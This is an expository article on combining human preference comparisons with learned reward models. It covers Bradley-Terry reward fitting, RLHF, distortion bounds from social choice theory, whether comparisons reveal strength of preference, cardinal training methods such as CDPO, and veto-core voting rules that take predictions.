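# Combining Human Preference Rankings with a Learned Reward Model

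## Rankings, reward models and the meaning of distortion

People who compare two answers from an AI system can usually say which one they prefer, but find it much harder to say by how much. Developers train language models largely on such comparisons, and estimate the strength of people's preferences with a reward model, a second model that learns from the comparisons to give any answer a numerical score. These scores predict what people value, and may be wrong. Combining the comparisons with the scores, so that good scores help and bad scores do limited damage, is partly a problem for machine learning and partly one for social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision.

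Social choice theorists distinguish ordinal from cardinal information. Ordinal information, such as a pairwise comparison or a full ranking, gives the order in which a person prefers the options. Cardinal information assigns each option a number, its value (or utility) for that person, and the differences between these numbers express strength of preference. An example is "x is worth 0.9 to me and y 0.1".

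### Comparisons in place of scores

Rankings are easier to give than numerical scores. *Utilitarian Distortion with Predictions* (Filos-Ratsikas, Kalantzis and Voudouris, 2025) describes sorting as a much lighter cognitive task than finding suitable numbers, and regards any attempt to collect numbers as error-prone. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues, 2022) adds that rankings help privacy, since people need not reveal exact values. With language models, nobody can write down in full what a good answer looks like, and people are far better at recognising acceptable behaviour than at describing it formally. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the turn to human feedback to this gap.

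Developers sometimes ask people for more than a ranking. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes both ratings of single answers and graded comparison scales. Early work by the AI company Anthropic used an eight-step scale, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. Anthropic, like other developers, then reduced these judgements to a binary signal before training its reward model, discarding information about how strong each preference was.

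### Fitting a reward model

The standard method rests on the Bradley-Terry model, which is an assumption about how people choose. If option x has value u(x) for a person and option y has value u(y), the person prefers x with probability

$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\beta\,(u(x)-u(y))\right)}.$$

When two options have equal value, the person chooses each half the time. The parameter β sets how strongly the choice depends on the difference in value. If the difference is 0.2, the person chooses the better option 73% of the time with β = 5 and 88% of the time with β = 10.

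To build the reward model, developers usually take a language model and add a small layer that turns its final internal state into a single number. Write $r_\theta(q,x)$ for the score of answer x to prompt q, where θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. Each training example consists of a prompt, the answer $x^+$ that a person chose and the answer $x^-$ that the person rejected. Maximum likelihood selects the θ that makes the observed choices most probable. This is the same as minimising the loss

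$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{(q,\,x^+,\,x^-)} \log \sigma\left(r_\theta(q,x^+)-r_\theta(q,x^-)\right), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

When the reward model scores the chosen answer one point above the rejected one, the comparison adds 0.31 to the loss. A tie adds 0.69, and scoring the chosen answer one point below adds 1.31. Training therefore raises the scores of chosen answers and lowers those of rejected ones, most strongly where the model has the order wrong.

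This formula depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, and the scores have no natural zero. The formula also doesn't contain β, so a perfect fit to one person's choices recovers β times the person's values, plus an unknown constant.

Pooling comparisons from many people can also hide disagreement among them. If the fitted reward for x is one point higher than for y, the model predicts that x will win 73% of their comparisons. The same fit results whether everyone slightly prefers x and chooses with some noise, or 73 people in 100 are certain about x and the other 27 are just as certain about y. Halpern and colleagues describe the usual procedure as treating the people who supply comparisons as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a shared truth.

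The reward model then goes to work in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow instructions, then collect comparisons and fit a reward model to them, and finally let the language model generate answers and adjust it so that the answers score well. In the last step they look for a policy π, meaning a probability distribution over answers for each prompt, that maximises

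$$\mathbb{E}\left[r_\theta(q,x)\right] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, the model before preference training. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new distribution is from the old one, and λ sets how heavily this difference is penalized. No person judges the answers at this stage, so an error in the reward model can pass directly into the language model.

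### Distortion

How much value does a decision-maker lose by seeing only an order? Procaccia and Rosenschein proposed a measure in 2006, for elections, and named it distortion. Take n people and m options, let $v_i(x)$ be the value of option x for person i, and let $W(x\mid v)=\sum_i v_i(x)$ be its total value. A rule f sees the rankings $\succ_v$ that follow from the values v, but not the values themselves. Its distortion is

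$$\text{distortion}(f) = \sup_{v}\ \frac{\max_x W(x\mid v)}{W\left(f(\succ_v)\mid v\right)}.$$

Distortion is a worst-case measure because the supremum covers every set of values that people could have. A distortion of 1 means that the rule always achieves the best possible total, and a distortion of 3 means that it always achieves at least a third of that total. Using averages instead of totals gives the same ratio because the number of people cancels.

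A ratio needs a zero point, which the Bradley-Terry fit does not provide. The ratio of 0.9 to 0.3 is 3, but adding 1 to both values lowers it to about 1.5 without changing their difference. A ratio of totals also needs a common scale across people. Shah (2026), in *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441*, notes that rescaling any one person's values doesn't change the rankings, so rankings alone cannot provide such a scale. The usual remedy is the unit-sum assumption, under which each person's values are non-negative and add up to 1. Some assumption of this sort is unavoidable, because *Metric Distortion of Social Choice Rules* (2016) reports that without one, every deterministic rule has unbounded distortion and the distortion of randomized rules grows at least in proportion to m. Unit-sum is more a convention about fairness than a fact about people, since it gives someone who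 cares deeply about the outcome no more total weight than someone who hardly cares.

Three people and three options are enough to show the loss. Ann and Ben both rank A above B above C, while Cleo ranks B above C above A. Here are two sets of unit-sum values that both produce these rankings.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First set:** Ann and Ben, each | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Cleo | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
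| Total | 1.80 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| **Second set:** Ann and Ben, each | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Cleo | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Total | 0.80 | 1.60 | 0.60 |

A is best under the first set and worth twice as much as B, while B is best under the second and worth twice as much as A. A rule that uses only the rankings must give the same answer in both cases, so if it selects a single option, it is wrong in at least one of them.

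Other values are even worse, because the definition lets values tie where the ranking shows an order. Suppose the rule picks A, but Ann and Ben are indifferent among all three options and Cleo cares only about B. Then A is worth 2/3 and B is worth 5/3, a ratio of 2.5, and no other values that fit the rankings give a higher ratio. If the rule picks B instead, A can be worth 7 times as much as B, which happens when Ann and Ben care only about A and Cleo is indifferent. C may be worth nothing to anybody. A is therefore the safest choice on these rankings, since no other option can be worth more than 2.5 times as much.

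### What rankings alone can guarantee

Plurality, the rule that elects the option with the most first places, also chooses A in that example. Caragiannis and Procaccia showed in 2011 that under unit-sum values plurality has worst-case distortion of order m², where m is the number of options. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) gives a short argument for the upper bound. With n voters, the plurality winner has at least n/m first places. Each of those voters values it at 1/m or more, because a favourite is worth at least the average. The winner's total is therefore at least n/m². No option can have a total above n, so the distortion is at most m².

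Caragiannis and co-authors showed in 2017 that no deterministic rule achieves a better order of growth. This can be seen in an election where m − 2 options share the first places evenly and the other two share the second places. If the rule elects an option with first places, its n/(m − 2) supporters may value all options equally, and everyone else may split their value equally between their top two. The winner's total value is then n/(m(m − 2)), while one of the second-place options has roughly n/4. If the rule elects an option that never comes first, every voter may value only their first choice, which gives the winner a total value of zero.

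This last possibility also makes the Borda rule fail. The rule awards points for each position in a ranking, so an option that everyone places second can win even if it has no value. Procaccia and Rosenschein found that Borda's distortion is unbounded.

Lotteries do much better, but Boutilier et al. proved in 2015 that no randomized rule can have distortion below order √m, where the formula uses the expected total instead of the total. To see why, suppose √m options divide the first places evenly. Any lottery must give at least one of them a probability of 1/√m or less. Suppose that option's supporters value nothing else, while all other voters value every option equally. The option is worth at least n/√m, but because the lottery rarely picks it, the lottery's expected total is at most about 3n/m. The ratio is therefore at least √m/3.

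Boutilier and colleagues designed a rule that comes very close to this limit. They also proposed a simpler rule, which half the time picks an option uniformly at random and otherwise picks one with probability proportional to its score. An option scores 1 for each first place, 1/2 for each second place, 1/3 for each third place and so on. Ebadian and colleagues later designed the first rule to reach order √m exactly. For 100 options, ignoring constants, the best achievable distortion is 10,000 with a deterministic rule and 10 with a randomized one.

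Rules can guarantee much lower distortion when values have a geometric structure. In the metric model, people and options are points in a space, and people rank nearer options higher. Distortion is now the total distance from people to the chosen option divided by the smallest total distance to any option. This inverts the earlier ratio because smaller distances are better. The best deterministic rule has distortion 3, whatever the number of options.

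Shah uses an example with two voters and two options to show why no deterministic rule can guarantee a distortion below 3. Options a and b are a distance Δ apart, and one voter prefers a while the other prefers b. If the first voter is exactly at a and the second is at the midpoint, the average cost is Δ/4 for a and 3Δ/4 for b. If the first voter is instead at the midpoint and the second is at b, the two costs swap but the rankings stay the same. Whichever option the rule picks may therefore have three times the average cost of the other. Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah proved the harder result in 2020, that some deterministic rule never does worse than 3. Distances prevent the extreme cases of the unit-sum model because anyone who ranks a above b must be at least Δ/2 from b, which sets a minimum cost for choosing b.

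A coin toss between a and b has an expected cost of Δ/2, a ratio of only 2. In general, though, no randomized rule can guarantee a ratio below about 2.1126. The best known guarantee is 2.1441, from a recent preprint by Shah, who obtained the proofs with the language model GPT-5.6-Sol and then verified them himself.

For the unit-sum model, *Computational Aspects of Distortion* (2026) treats the worst-case growth rates as largely settled and studies how to compute the exact distortion of a given rule. These growth rates are discouraging for language models, because the number of possible answers to a prompt, m, is practically unlimited, and a guarantee that weakens as m grows is soon of little use. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) applied distortion to RLHF by replacing fixed rankings with noisy Bradley-Terry comparisons, which makes bounds independent of m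 possible.

### Adding a prediction nobody has to trust

Another way past these limits is to give the rule more information without assuming that the information is right. Computer scientists had already studied this approach in caching, where a computer with a small fast memory must keep deciding which stored item to discard, and the best choice depends on future requests. Lykouris and Vassilvitskii, in *Competitive caching with machine learned advice* (2018), gave the algorithm a machine-learned forecast, with a performance guarantee that depends on the forecast's accuracy. Even with simple predictors, their algorithm did better than the standard policy of discarding the item that has gone unused for longest.

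In voting, the rule receives a prediction p along with the rankings. The prediction may name the best option or give each person's value for each option. It can come from a reward model, but Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues stress that any unreliable source will do, including people's own rough attempts to put numbers on their preferences. A reward model can more easily name the best option, since its highest-scoring answer is a natural guess. Its scores belong to no particular person and have no fixed zero, so someone must convert them before using them as predicted values.

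Two numbers describe how well such a hybrid rule f performs. Consistency is its worst-case distortion when the prediction is correct:

$$\text{consistency}(f) = \sup_{v,\,p\,:\;p\text{ is correct for }v}\ \frac{\max_x W(x\mid v)}{W\left(f(\succ_v,p)\mid v\right)}.$$

Robustness is the same ratio with no condition on the prediction:

$$\text{robustness}(f) = \sup_{v,\,p}\ \frac{\max_x W(x\mid v)}{W\left(f(\succ_v,p)\mid v\right)}.$$

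Lower values are better for both consistency and robustness. Robustness can never be lower than consistency, because its worst case also includes correct predictions. According to *Online metric algorithms with untrusted predictions* (2020), Purohit and co-authors first defined these measures for algorithms with predictions, and later papers vary the exact definitions enough to make their results hard to compare.

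At one extreme, a rule always chooses the option that is best according to the prediction. Its consistency is 1, the best possible value, but its robustness is unbounded under unit-sum values. In the example above, a prediction that favored C could have left Ann, Ben and Cleo with nothing. At the other extreme, a rule doesn't use the prediction and runs plurality on the rankings. Its consistency and robustness are both of order m², because the prediction's accuracy doesn't affect the outcome.

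A rule can toss a fair coin to decide whether to follow the prediction or ignore it. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues point out that, when options are measured by their value, this secures at least half of the best total if the prediction is right, and at least half of what the ordinal rule would have secured if it is wrong. The approach fails with costs, because a 50% chance of an arbitrarily bad option makes the expected cost arbitrarily high. It is also unavailable to a rule that must commit to a single option. Most predictions are neither perfect nor worthless, so researchers also bound distortion as a function of the prediction error, η, which each paper defines for its own rule.

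The word "consistency" has two other established meanings in the same literature. Statisticians call an estimator consistent if it converges to the true value as data accumulate. Gölz and colleagues use the word in this sense when they observe that many Bradley-Terry comparisons by one person with fixed values would reveal those values up to a constant. A hybrid rule's consistency concerns a single decision in which the prediction happens to be right, however it came about, rather than what happens with unlimited data.

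A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other in head-to-head majority votes, and voting theorists call a rule Condorcet-consistent if it elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. The Condorcet winner need not have high value. In the example, A beats both B and C by two votes to one, so every Condorcet-consistent rule elects A, even though A has half the value of B under the second set of values.

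## Proofs about what comparisons reveal of strength of preference

Even an unlimited number of comparisons may not determine the strength of people's preferences. How much comparisons reveal depends on whether people's answers are noisy, whether the same person answers more than once, and whether each comparison stays within one prompt. The proofs in this section are about whether two different sets of values could produce exactly the same comparisons, in which case no method that uses only comparisons could distinguish them. Most of them assume infinite data to rule out sampling error.

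### One person who never errs

Suppose a person values x at 0.9, y at 0.6 and z at 0.1, and always picks the option with the higher value. They would give the same answers if they valued y at only 0.2. Any strictly increasing transformation of the values preserves the ranking, so the ranking determines the values only up to such a transformation.

This matters when outcomes are uncertain. A person choosing between y for certain and a coin toss between x and z, which is worth 0.5 on average, should take y if y is worth 0.6 and the coin toss if y is worth 0.2. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out more generally that noiseless preferences over outcomes yield only an ordinal utility, which is usually not enough to decide between actions with uncertain results.

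Asking people directly about gambles would fill the gap. If a person is indifferent between y and a gamble that gives x with probability p and z otherwise, then the value of y lies a fraction p of the way from z to x. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that consistent preferences over gambles fix a person's values up to a positive scale factor and a constant. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) extends this to tasks with many steps, where a person compares whole sequences of actions. Because rewards add up along a sequence, the order of the sums can also restrict their sizes. In some environments, noiseless comparisons of sequences fix the rewards up to a scale factor, while in others they leave open every change that preserves the order of the rewards and keeps zero at zero.

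### One person who answers with noise

Noise makes comparisons more informative. If a person follows the Bradley-Terry model and picks x over y with probability p, turning the formula around gives

$$u(x)-u(y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) restates a result by Skalse and co-authors that choice probabilities of this form determine the total reward of every sequence of actions, up to one constant. The error rate indicates how strong a preference is, because errors become rarer as the difference in value grows.

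Skalse and colleagues warn that this result relies heavily on the exact form of the noise. A person who picks x 73% of the time values it 0.2 above y if β is 5, but only 0.1 above y if β is 10. An unknown β that is the same for all pairs only rescales the values, but if β varies between pairs, the formula gives the wrong relative sizes.

Without any assumption about noise, choice frequencies don't even reveal which option a person prefers. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer explain why in *Time Will Tell* (2018). If a person's valuation fluctuates so that x seems better by 0.1 on 80% of occasions and y seems better by 0.9 on the other 20%, the person picks x four times out of five but values y more on average, by 0.10. An assumption of symmetric noise rules this case out, but nobody can check that assumption from choices alone, because the fluctuations can't be observed.

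The data also contain far fewer comparisons of each answer than the theorem requires. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) contrasts reward modeling with Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from anonymous language models. Chatbot Arena had more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, an average of over 26,000 per model, whereas an answer in a reward model's training data typically appears in a single comparison. Even with repeated comparisons, strong preferences would be hard to measure, because the formula is very steep near certainty. With β = 5, mistaking a 99% choice probability for 99.5% changes the estimated difference by 0.14, while mistaking 50% for 50.5% changes it by 0.004.

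### Many people, one answer each

Now let different people supply the comparisons. Take β = 5, and suppose that a quarter of users value x above y by 1, while the other three quarters value y above x by 0.2. On average x is better, by 0.25 × 1 − 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.10. Users in the smaller group pick x 99.3% of the time and users in the larger group 26.9% of the time, so x wins

$$0.25 \times 0.993 + 0.75 \times 0.269 \approx 0.45$$

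of all comparisons. A reward model fitted to these comparisons therefore puts y first.

The reversal happens because the Bradley-Terry curve flattens as differences grow. A difference of 0.2 moves a user's choice probability 23 points away from an even split, but a difference five times as large moves it only about twice as far, 49 points. A pooled win rate therefore underweights strong preferences relative to their size.

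More users would not help, because a population in which everybody values y above x by 0.04 also produces a win rate of 45%, and in that population y is better. With one comparison per user, the two populations generate identical data. Gölz and colleagues turned this into a general proof. In their construction, a small minority cares only about one special option, and everyone else slightly prefers each of the other options to it. They balance the groups so that every option wins exactly half of its comparisons. The special option has the highest average value, but no method can identify it more reliably than by guessing, and the resulting loss grows with β.

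*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example in which the error has no limit. If 70% of users slightly prefer one option and 30% prefer the other by an amount M, the fitted reward is higher for the majority's option however large M becomes. The paper also explains the mechanism in a special case, where values are linear in an answer's features and feature differences are normally distributed. Standard fitting then recovers a weighted average of users' preferences, in which each user's weight is the average variance of their choices. Users with very strong preferences almost always make the same choice in a given comparison, so they have almost no weight.

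If disagreement is symmetric, meaning that deviations above and below the average are equally likely, comparisons reveal the order of the options' average values but not their sizes. Of two options, the one with the higher average value then wins more than half of the comparisons. Aouad and colleagues use this in a method that fits only which option the majority prefers in each pair. In simulations that did not impose symmetry, with artificial users modeled on real people, the method disagreed with the population's true average preferences on 8% of comparisons, compared with 12% for standard fitting. It would still choose y in the 25%/75% example, where all the strong preferences are on one side.

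Asking each user about the same pair several times is a more general approach. In that example, about 30% of users would pick x twice in a row, compared with 20% if everyone slightly preferred y, so two answers per user are enough to tell the two populations apart. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, worked out how many answers a method needs to rank options correctly by average value in every case. The obvious method estimates each user's value difference by maximum likelihood, within the range of possible values, and averages the estimates. It can need on the order of 1/Δ² answers per user, where Δ is the smallest gap in average value between two options, because cutting off estimates at the edge of the range biases them toward the middle.

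One of their better methods needs only order log(1/Δ), which they prove to be the best possible. If x wins W of a user's d comparisons, the method estimates that user's value difference as

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(H_W - H_{d-W}\right), \qquad H_k = 1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1k, \quad H_0=0.$$

The expected value of this estimate is the sum of the first d terms of an infinite series that adds up to the true difference. With d = 1, the sum is just the first term, which depends only on the win rate. In the 25%/75% example, the expected average first favors x at twelve answers per user.

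Twelve answers is a lot to ask of each user. Aiyer and Shao note that an early Chatbot Arena dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each, and those votes covered many different prompts. Their proof also assumes that β is known and that a user's answers are independent. If a user remembers the first answer and repeats it eleven times, the repeats add no information.

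### Many prompts

Training a language model to do better on one prompt can make it worse on another. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that comparisons between answers to the same prompt cannot determine which trade-off is preferred, even when all the comparisons reflect one developer's preferences. Suppose two policies differ only on prompts q₁ and q₂, with π₁ giving the better answer to q₁ and π₂ the better answer to q₂. Two developers could agree about which answer is better on every prompt, yet one prefers π₁ overall because she cares more about q₁, while the other prefers π₂ because he cares more about q₂. Their comparisons are identical, so an algorithm that uses only comparisons must choose the same policy for both, and one of them gets the wrong policy.

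In the paper's example, one model corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100, and another polishes the style of two other answers, an improvement worth 0.2 for each. The second model wins on two of the three prompts.

The proof treats each comparison as a fixed yes or no, so its conclusion may not apply to the Bradley-Terry model. The paper also shows that two reward functions rank all policies in the same way exactly when they differ only by one positive scale factor and a separate constant for each prompt. If β were the same for every prompt, a perfect Bradley-Terry fit would leave only that scale factor and those constants undetermined, so it would settle the trade-offs.

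Whitfill and Slocum doubt that choice frequencies measure importance in this way. Nearly everyone will prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with it, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice, so the frequencies are almost equal even though the medical choice matters more. Their statistical objection, that the value differences they collected don't follow the logistic distribution, is weaker because the Bradley-Terry model makes an assumption about noise in the choice between two given answers, not about how value differences vary from one pair to the next.

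#### Collecting and training on cardinal judgements

To measure strength of preference directly, Whitfill and Slocum asked people for their willingness to pay, meaning the most they would be happy to spend to get the better answer instead of the worse one. The payments were hypothetical. Five paid labellers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, gave more than 25,000 such judgements on conversations from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset. For part of the data, they rated improvements relative to a reference improvement worth 1 instead of in money. Comparing answers and giving a number reportedly took roughly 6–10% longer than a plain comparison. On a small separate set, the labellers' judgements agreed about 67% of the time.

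The experiments start from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. Trade-offs between prompts occur in DPO. In one run, 27 of 100 tracked validation examples ended with a worse loss than at the start. The cardinal version, CDPO, trains the model so that its implied difference in reward between two answers matches the stated willingness to pay.

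The most direct test used pairs of policies that differed on only three prompts, few enough for a labeller to judge which policy was better overall. In 401 cases, CDPO matched the labeller's choice 90% of the time and DPO 83%. The entire gap comes from 48 cases in which the methods differed. The authors had piloted several designs and expanded this one after promising results, so an independent replication would be desirable.

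A larger experiment replaced human values with the scores of an existing reward model. CDPO trained on the exact score differences, and DPO only on their signs. CDPO reached about 50% higher average reward, and did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after 14,000. This shows how useful accurate preference strengths would be, but the experiment did not test whether people can supply them.

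The last experiment trained a language model with 7 billion parameters on the human judgements.

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Favors the preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as rated by an AI judge | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, only differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, only differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
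| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO got barely more comparisons right than DPO overall, but it was more accurate on the important ones and less accurate on style. The paper reports no significance tests for these figures, and the results depend heavily on how strongly training penalizes departures from the reference policy. With the weakest penalty tested, the scores weighted by willingness to pay were 47.2% for DPO and 75.6% for CDPO. With the strongest, they were 22.8% and 28.2%. CDPO scored higher each time, but the size of the benefit remains uncertain.

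### When the order is enough

Some uses of a reward model don't require strength of preference. If a language model writes ten answers to a prompt and the system shows the one with the highest score, any reward model that ranks the ten correctly will pick the best one. Sun and colleagues therefore argue that a reward model only needs to be correct up to an increasing transformation, and that developers can replace the Bradley-Terry fit with an ordinary classifier that predicts whether an answer will win.

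They also prove that a model that agrees closely enough with noisy human comparisons must mostly agree with the true order. With one choice of parameters, the bound guarantees the true order on 70% of pairs only if the model matches 99.75% of human judgements and people are right at least 97% of the time on 95% of pairs. Labellers who agree with each other only 67% of the time are far from that accurate.

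According to a general test from Skalse and colleagues, missing information is harmless when every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. Choosing the best answer to one prompt for one person passes this test. Trading off between prompts fails it, as in the case of the two developers. Trading off between people also fails, because a sum of values changes when one person's values are stretched.

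The usual training step in RLHF also depends on more than the order of the rewards, even for a single prompt. With a penalty λ for leaving the reference policy, the best policy gives answer x a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\exp(r(x)/\lambda)$. Suppose λ = 1 and the reference policy gives three answers equal probability. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 then give probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. Raising the middle reward to 1.9 keeps the order but changes the probabilities to 49%, 44% and 7%.

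### The circularity objection

If comparisons don't reveal strength of preference, it is unclear how a hybrid rule could get it from a reward model, since developers usually fit reward models to comparisons. Whitfill and Slocum raise this objection against earlier training methods that adjust for strength of preference, because those methods infer it from a reward model trained on ordinal data.

A proposition by Skalse and colleagues makes the objection precise by showing that nothing computed from a data source can distinguish possibilities that the source itself leaves ambiguous. In the 25%/75% example, the divided population and the one that slightly prefers y produce the same comparisons, and therefore the same fitted reward model. A rule that receives both the comparisons and the model's scores can't tell the populations apart any better than a rule that receives only the comparisons.

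The reward model still contributes the Bradley-Terry assumption, which is useful to the extent that it is true. It also generalizes from one item to another, and Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) observe in *ResponseRank* that standard RLHF gets all its information about strength of preference from this generalization. If answers with invented facts lose nearly every comparison, the model can give a new answer of that kind a very low score before anyone has judged it. A reward model trained on a large pool of comparisons can therefore help a rule that has rankings from only a few people, though it carries over only a pattern of wins and losses.

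Generalization also depends on which answers the model treats as alike. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, consider three answers in a cycle, where the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each in two thirds of comparisons. No scores can fit this, because score differences around a cycle must add up to zero, while these win rates require them to add up to 3 log 2, or about 2.1. A model with a coarse internal representation may treat two of the answers as identical and so hide part of the conflict. A finer representation loses less information but exposes more cycles that no single score can fit. On synthetic data and three real preference datasets, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. The scores therefore partly reflect the chosen level of detail,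 which is unrelated to how strongly people prefer one answer to another.

### Independent evidence of strength

The objection no longer applies if the reward model also learns from something other than comparisons. Ratings are the most familiar option, but people use rating scales differently, and a rating of 5 need not be worth five times a rating of 1. Whitfill and Slocum prefer money because ratios between amounts are meaningful. They also suggest choices between lotteries for future work. People can state how confident they are in a choice, but Kaufmann and colleagues caution that explicit strength judgements take extra effort and that people have limited insight into their own preferences. Confidence also has the spelling-mistake problem, since someone can be certain about a trivial difference.

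Response times need no extra question. People tend to decide faster when one option is clearly better for them, and Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that this regularity can replace assumptions about noise. Suppose a person picks x with probability p > 1/2, and let $F_x(t)$ and $F_y(t)$ be the shares of x choices and y choices made within time t. If

$$F_y(t) \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,F_x(t) \quad \text{for all } t,$$

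then x is worth at least as much as y to that person, whatever the shape of the noise. The condition excludes cases like the one above, where a person usually leans slightly toward x but occasionally wants y very much. Those occasional choices of y would be fast and would violate the inequality.

With symmetric noise, response times also show which of two preferences is stronger. Suppose option z is chosen with probability p and the perceived value difference in its favor averages m. That difference falls below zero with probability 1 − p, so by symmetry it exceeds 2m with the same probability. The choices made when it exceeds 2m are the fastest choices of z and make up a share (1 − p)/p of all choices of z. The slowest of them therefore takes the response time that corresponds to a difference of 2m. If z is chosen 80% of the time, this is the time within which the fastest quarter of z choices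 are made. A shorter time means a stronger preference.

Both results require many timed repetitions of the same choice. Kaufmann and colleagues designed ResponseRank for ordinary preference data, where each comparison has one response time. It sorts each labeller's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give larger score differences to the faster ones. In synthetic tests with simulated response times, it needed 61–83% as much data to match the standard Bradley-Terry fit. Their language-model experiments measured strength of preference by agreement among labellers instead of response times. Agreement is weaker evidence here because it is a property of the comparisons themselves and can't separate how strongly labellers prefer an answer from how many of them prefer it.

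ResponseRank compares response times only within one labeller or another uniform group, because some people read faster. Every other source is also hard to compare across people. Choices between gambles don't determine each person's scale, and someone with little money will offer less for the same improvement. Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's amounts by that labeller's standard deviation, which is reasonable for estimating a single developer's preferences. But in a population whose members really differ in how much they care, this step can change which option comes out better. In the 25%/75% example, x is better by 0.10 on the original values, but y is better by 0.50 if everyone's difference between x and y is rescaled to 1.

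## Worst-case theorems when the prediction names the best option

The metric model measures how bad an option is for a person by the distance between them. In this model, no deterministic rule that uses only rankings can guarantee a distortion below 3. A rule can do so if it also has a correct prediction, even one that only names the option with the lowest average distance.

### Plurality Veto

The first rule to reach distortion 3 searched for an option that satisfied a complicated matching condition. *PLURALITYVETO* (Kizilkaya and Kempe, 2022) replaced the search with a short procedure. Each option starts with one point for each voter who ranks it first. The voters then take turns, in any order, and each removes a point from the option they like least among those that still have points. The last option to lose its points wins.

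Here is an election with five voters.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters 1 and 2 | A | B | C |
| Voter 3 | B | A | C |
| Voters 4 and 5 | C | B | A |

A and C start with two points each, and B with one. Voters 1 and 2 remove both of C's points. Voter 3 also likes C least, but C is already out, so A loses a point instead. Voter 4 removes A's last point, and voter 5 has only B left to veto. B therefore wins, although only one voter ranked it first.

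The proof that the winner costs at most three times as much as the best option takes a few lines. Every veto removes a point that came from somebody's first place, so the vetoes pair each voter v with a voter v′, and everyone appears exactly once in each role. Let t be the favorite of v′, let w be the winner and let x be the best option. When v vetoed t, w still had points, so v likes w at least as much as t. Hence

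$$d(v,w) \le d(v,t) \le d(v,x)+d(x,v')+d(v',t) \le d(v,x)+2\,d(v',x).$$

The second step is the triangle inequality (a detour is never shorter than the direct route). The third holds because v′ is at least as close to t as to x. Averaged over all pairs, the distance to w is at most three times the distance to x.

Each voter answers only two questions, one about their favorite and one about their least favorite among the remaining options. But the order of voting can affect the result. For example, A wins if the voters go in the order 3, 2, 1, 4, 5. Kizilkaya and Kempe's *Generalized Veto Core and a Practical Voting Rule with Optimal Metric Distortion* (2023) removes this dependence on order by letting all voters take away points continuously and at the same time, which makes B the winner here. This version can still elect an option that every voter ranks below the same other option. *Regularizing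 the Veto Core* (2026) fixes this and keeps distortion 3.

### The veto core

The pairing argument also works when voters and options have unequal weights, provided the voters' total weight equals the options' total weight. An option X is in the veto core if we can divide each voter's weight among options that the voter ranks no higher than X, so that every option receives exactly its own weight.

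Equivalently, the veto core contains the options that no group of voters can block. A group can block an option if the group weighs more than that option plus all the options that at least one member ranks below it. In the example, each voter weighs 1 and each option weighs 1 per first-place vote. Voters 1, 2 and 3 can block C because they weigh 3 and C weighs only 2. No group can block A or B.

Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah proved in 2020 that the core is nonempty for all weights. Kizilkaya and Kempe later gave a shorter proof by running the veto procedure with fractional points.

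The choice of weights determines whom the rule protects. If all m options have equal weight, any group larger than 1/m of the voters can block an option that all its members rank last. This protects minorities but weakens the guarantee on average cost. *Learning-Augmented Metric Distortion via (p,q)-Veto Core* (Berger, Feldman and colleagues, 2023) shows that every option in the core has distortion at most 1 + 2/μ, where μ is the smallest ratio of an option's share of the weight to its share of first places. Weights proportional to first places have μ = 1, so the bound is 3. Equal weights can have μ as low as 1/m, so the bound can rise to 2m + 1.

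### Giving extra weight to the predicted option

Berger and colleagues used this result to build a hybrid rule. The rule receives the name of one option, ĉ, and gives it additional weight, so that it becomes harder to block. A parameter δ, at least 0 and below 1, sets how far to trust the prediction. Their guarantees follow if the weight of option c is

$$q(c)=\mu\cdot\frac{\text{first places of }c}{n}+(1-\mu)\cdot\mathbf{1}[c=\hat c], \qquad \mu=\frac{1-\delta}{1+\delta},$$

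where n is the number of voters and the last factor is 1 for the predicted option and 0 for all others. With δ = 0 the prediction has no effect. As δ approaches 1, almost all the weight goes to ĉ.

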